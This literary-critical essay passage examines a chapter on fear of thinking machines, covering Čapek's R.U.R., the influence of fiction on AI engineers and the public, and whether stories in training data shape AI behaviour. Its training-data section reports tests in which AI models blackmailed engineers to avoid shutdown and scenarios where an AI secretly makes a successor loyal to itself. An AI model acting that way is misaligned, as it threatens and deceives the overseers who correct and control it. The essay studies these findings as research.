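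This column, which is almost pure vitalism, supports March-Russell's argument more than any other document does. But it puts the play outside his subject, machine intelligence, because Čapek insists that his robots are not machines. Čapek's vitalism is also unusual, because he sees life as a mystery but thinks it can enter a material that a chemist invented. Sleigh points out that researchers in artificial life, who tend to define life by how a system is organized, are awkward heirs to Čapek, and that Lana Sinapayen says so in her essay for the Šimek volume.

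The column should not settle the matter, because Čapek wrote it fifteen years after the play in response to a fashion for tin men. In 1923 he had talked more about manufacturing and less about souls than he did in the column.

### The machine or the employer

In the third act of *R.U.R.*, with robots massed outside the house, the managers argue about who is to blame. Hallemeier, who trains the robots, blames only them. Gall blames himself for changing them, and Helena says that she made him do it. Busman calculates that only about one robot in a million has Gall's improvements, so the change hardly matters, and concludes that the real cause is the number of robots. He denies that the managers chose that number, since "It's the demand that controls the output."

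Alquist blames everyone in the room, and above all the shareholders: "their dividends are the ruin of mankind". Domin despises the dividends but regrets nothing, because he wanted to abolish poverty.

Only Hallemeier blames the robots alone, which counts against calling the play technophobic. Blaming only the employer is also too narrow, because governments wanted soldiers, customers wanted cheap cloth, and Gall says that people would stone anyone who proposed to stop production. Busman's arithmetic does not settle the question either, because Radius, one of Gall's few hundred robots, leads the attack. Bolton argues that Čapek lets each character explain the world and privileges none of them. He still thinks that Čapek meant to show how science and the market justify each other, and he finds it strange that the essays in the Šimek volume barely discuss the pride of people who try to create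 life. In his 2025 review, Stefan Poser says the volume focuses on the effects of robots and AI on society.

Young Rossum connects the fear of machines with the anger at their owners. He designs a being that is only a worker because that is the cheapest kind. Čapek gives readers reason to dread this creature, but what makes it dreadful results from Rossum's business decision.

### Whose life begins at the end

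In Selver and Playfair's version, the ending looks like the return of the human race. Alquist hears laughter and cries out, "human beings". He then notes that Helena is shy and that Primus protects her, and his last words are "Adam—Eve." According to the synopsis printed with their text, "mankind is about to start afresh". On the gender reading, the ending would also restore gender roles, since the sexless throng gives way to a strong man and a timid woman.

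The fuller text is less reassuring. In the closing speech that Šimek translates, Alquist rejoices that "life will not perish", though this does not mean that mankind will survive. He sends the couple off with the words from Genesis about dominion over every living thing. Bolton finds ironies in the speech and connects Domin's name with dominion, so the new pair may be starting with the idea that ruined the old world.

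Other robots have also begun to change by then. In a passage from Šimek's third act, they say that something enters into them and that they struggle with "thoughts that are not from us". This fits Čapek's 1935 statement that life in the robots is fulfilled when they acquire souls. It suggests that their life is more their own than borrowed from humans.

The love scene contains lines that support each reading. Primus has dreamed that he and Helena spoke "a strange new language" that he did not understand. She has found an abandoned cottage with two dogs and their puppies, and asks him, "What am I for, Primus?" He doesn't know, but tells her that she is beautiful. Nobody in the factory would have accepted that answer, because every robot there had a job. Yet the pair convince Alquist by laughing, weeping and offering to die for each other, which he recognizes as human behavior. Čapek never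 reveals whether they can have children. Alquist, the last man alive, names them Adam and Eve as they leave, so even here a human observer has the final word on what an artificial mind is, a habit March-Russell objects to at the end of his chapter.

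## Whether stories about robots shape real AI, and how the chapter has been received

Alquist names the last two robots Adam and Eve because Genesis is the story he knows. Cave, Dihal and Dillon, the editors of *AI Narratives*, think people also understand real machines through stories they know. In a passage of their introduction that Henrickson quotes, they write that stories of intelligent machines "form the backdrop against which AI systems are being developed", and that people interpret and assess AI against this backdrop too. The evidence for the claim about engineers differs from the evidence for the claim about everybody else.

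### The theory behind the claim

The editors start from the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, developed with Sang-Hyun Kim in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) describes such an imaginary as a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions keep stable and that helps start and justify joint action.

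Few of the stories in the book meet that definition. Nobody wants the future in *R.U.R.*, and no government ever adopted "The Machine Stops" as a plan. The editors therefore widen the concept to include visions that only some people hold or that unsettle institutions, and stories told by people without power. Without that change, March-Russell's material would hardly belong in the book. But an imaginary in Jasanoff's sense has effects almost by definition, because institutions act on it. A novel that frightened a few thousand readers may have had no effect on technology, so somebody has to demonstrate its effect separately.

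March-Russell adds a history of the fear of thinking machines and its sources. This history is useful even if no engineer has ever read Villiers, because it shows that writers worried about such machines long before anyone could build a computer. The fear therefore did not begin as a reaction to anything AI did.

A literary history can't show that the fear changed a machine or a law. The only ban on machines among March-Russell's main examples is the fictional one in *Erewhon*. To show that a novel influenced a real design or statute, a historian would need other evidence, such as an engineer's notes or the record of a parliamentary debate. The route is even less direct for his French, German and Czech writers, whose work could reach an American laboratory only through translations, films or hearsay. Čapek's play was altered in the process, though his word "robot" survived intact.

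The editors' side has also described these stories in a way that is hard to reconcile with the claim. Oxford University Press' *Why we like a good robot story*, a 2020 blog post about the book, ends by calling them "always really stories about ourselves". If so, they are poor guides to how a machine will behave, even if they affect what people do with one. The post also cites Minsoo Kang, one of the book's contributors, who thinks Freud was wrong to look only at the fears that automata arouse, since people have also attached hopes to them. The same objection could be made to a history of technophobia.

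### Warnings against taking the stories seriously

Some critics think stories do affect how people see AI, and regret it. Hermann warned about such stories in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020). Vicsek and Pinter report that she later criticized the familiar plot in which an AI develops a mind of its own and turns on humanity, arguing that it distracts people from the risks of the AI they already have.

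Gabriel Recchia makes a related complaint in the last chapter of *AI Narratives*. He used computational methods to look for patterns in English-language film and television about AI, and found the word "control" throughout, often in connection with humans or machines losing it. On screen, circuits malfunction or robots rebel. He points out that real systems tend to go wrong by doing exactly what their instructions reward. For example, a robot meant to keep a pancake off the floor learns to throw it as high as it can. Recchia thinks screenwriters inflate implausible fears, miss real dangers and waste good plots.

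His complaint fits *R.U.R.* quite well, since the play has both malfunctioning robots (Robot's Cramp) and a robot rebellion. It doesn't fit *Erewhon* or "The Machine Stops", which are about dependence on machines, a danger that Recchia's films mostly leave out.

Recchia's line between implausible and genuine risks has also become harder to draw since 2020. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) discuss tests in which AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were invented and no real engineer was threatened, but the events resemble a film plot. Kutasov and colleagues, who work on the Claude models at the AI company Anthropic, suspect that science fiction is partly the cause of the models' behaviour.

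### What engineers take from fiction

The evidence about engineers is mostly what they say about themselves. Researchers who interviewed twenty practising AI scientists in the UK reported on a London School of Economics blog, LSE (2022), that literature plays a part in six areas of the field, including how scientists choose careers and research topics, think about ethics and explain their work to the public. But they also wrote that claims of direct influence are "very rare", and that many of these claims turn out to be apocryphal or less clear-cut than they seem.

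In *Reading Robots*, the literary scholar DeFalco (2025) makes the much stronger claim that robots in fiction directly affect the ones engineers build. She notes that robot designers often name *Star Wars*, Isaac Asimov's novels and Pixar films as inspiration for how their machines look and behave. She also quotes the roboticist Alan Winfield, who calls real robotics "a science born out of fiction" and considers this both a blessing and a curse. Fiction gives roboticists motivation and thought experiments, but it also leaves them explaining to a disappointed public "why robotics has failed to deliver when it hasn't".

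Beguš (2025), in *Artificial Humanities*, argues that fiction helped push AI towards imitating people. Her main example is the Greek myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who fell in love with his statue, which she traces through Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* to chatbots and social robots. The early chatbot Eliza was named after Shaw's heroine, a flower seller who learns to talk like a duchess. Villiers's tale of an android is a similar story. Beguš wants developers to treat AI as fundamentally nonhuman instead, which is close to March-Russell's closing remark about a machine consciousness separate from the human gaze.

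These accounts are plausible, but names and faces are the easiest things to borrow from a story, and borrowing them does not show that the story changed how the machine works. DeFalco and Beguš also mainly describe engineers who liked a fictional robot and wanted to make one. That supports the editors' general claim but gives little support to the part that March-Russell's chapter would illustrate, because a designer inspired by C-3PO is not acting on technophobia.

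### What the public takes from fiction

Vicsek and Pinter studied how the public imagines AI through 60 interviews with undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, who did not study science or engineering. They held half the interviews in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had come out. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. To distinguish what students could imagine from what they believed, they asked separately what each student expected to happen.

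Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. Many students described the bad future just by naming a title ("Like the Matrix!"). Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare, smart homes and robots that do the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

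Most of the students, however, thought science fiction contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Only two thought it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The students tended to put the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away. A few had become more optimistic about AI because they found the films so one-sided. The second group also relied less on films, since they had used the technology themselves.

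One student remarked, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The remark supports the more generous reading of March-Russell's "template", as a shared type of story. Another student imagined a bad future without an uprising, in which robots did everything until people were no longer useful, and compared it to the film *WALL-E*. Forster and Alquist feared much the same thing, although nothing in the interview shows that her idea came from theirs.

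The sample is small and unrepresentative, and interviews can't establish what the students would have thought without the films. The Hungarian literature review *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, which covers English-language work published until 2025, finds that science fiction serves as a frame of reference for AI, but that its effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

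### Stories in the training data

The editors were thinking of people when they wrote about a backdrop. Stories can now also influence AI directly, because developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of text that include fiction and arguments about AI. If much of that text describes treacherous machines, a model might learn that this is how an AI behaves. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the developers intended.

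Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four fairly small models that differed mainly in the material about AI in their training data. The first got ordinary web text. The second got web text without most of the material about AI or passages about hostile nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two got ordinary text plus about one per cent machine-written documents, which described misbehaving AI for one model and well-behaved AI for the other.

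The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The extra documents covered only some of these situations, so the researchers could check whether any effect extended to the others.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
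|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. The extra bad examples raised the misaligned rate by only six points, and had no effect in situations they didn't cover. After a standard second stage of training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe, the model with the bad examples even did better than the ordinary one. The advantage of the good examples lasted through this stage. When both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the misaligned rate was 9% for the model with good examples and 34% for the ordinary one.

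Removing text about AI helped too, but this is weak evidence about novels, because the filter also removed news and research. Tice and colleagues tried fiction by itself by adding an AI companion to out-of-copyright stories such as *Huckleberry Finn*. The results were poor, and much worse than those from dry documents about what an AI did in a crisis. They suggest that too much of a story is plot and scenery, though the dry documents were also more like the test. Their models were far less capable than the best ones, and the test had them choose between two written options rather than act.

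Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They trained a model on machine-written stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was about blackmail, yet the model behaved better in the tests. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They believe Claude had "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't prove it, since such stories could help regardless of what caused the problem. One of their most efficient remedies contained no fiction, only conversations in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma.

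A year earlier, the AI Futures Project had argued against this worry in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group had a stake in the question, because critics had accused it of making AI more dangerous by publishing a scenario in which AI takes over. It replied that later training shapes a model's values much more than the text it first learns from, that Claude did not behave like the Terminator, and that anything the group wrote was "a drop in the ocean" of training text.

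The two 2026 studies weaken the first reply, because in both the benefit of good examples survived later training. But the small, short-lived effect of the bad examples in the Tice experiment is roughly what the AI Futures Project would have predicted. The point about the ocean also still holds, especially for the works March-Russell discusses. *Erewhon* and *R.U.R.* can only be a minute fraction of what a model trains on, and neither team tested old novels about dangerous machines separately. The experiments make it credible that writing about AI affects AI, but they don't show that modernist writing about the fear of machines has had that effect.

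### Reviews and citations

Henrickson gives March-Russell more attention than other reviewers of *AI Narratives* have, though she quotes him only once. She uses his final remark on machine consciousness to introduce her main criticism, that the contributors always measure machines against people and never deal adequately with a machine's intellectual autonomy. She thinks they mostly restate the accepted idea of intelligent machines as superhuman, as slaves or as both, which is less imaginative than she had expected from a book about imaginative thinking. Her criticism reflects fairly well on March-Russell, who at least identifies the gap, but she credits Megan Ward's chapter on Victorian ideas of creativity with the first cautious attempt to fill it.

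She also wanted the contributors to refer to one another more, so that they would repeat fewer examples. Dihal and March-Russell, who read *R.U.R.* in opposite ways, would have been a good pair to start with.

Other reviewers had different favourites. One singled out E. R. Truitt on medieval artificial intelligence and Julie Park on speaking machines, praised Dihal on slavery, and did not discuss March-Russell. Another admired the book mainly for its comprehensiveness. Lawrence-Archer, chief operating officer of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the UK government had set up to advise it on AI, reviewed the book in an essay that also covered a book about prejudice in algorithms. The editors' claim depends on links between stories and policy, such as advisers who read about AI narratives, but reading the book is not evidence that it changed any rule.

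Web searches for the chapter's title turn up no later work that clearly cites it. Such searches miss many books and subscription journals, so there may well be citations they don't show. Limited access may partly explain the lack of visible citations, since the University of Kent's repository has the chapter's abstract but not its text, and the hardback cost £55.

Scholars do cite his other work. Adam Stock and his co-editor Miranda Iossifidis, for example, cite March-Russell's 2015 book for its comparison of modernism with science fiction. In research on robots, scholars usually credit the editors of *AI Narratives* instead. When DeFalco gives examples of scholars who work on robot fiction, she names Cave and Dihal but not March-Russell.
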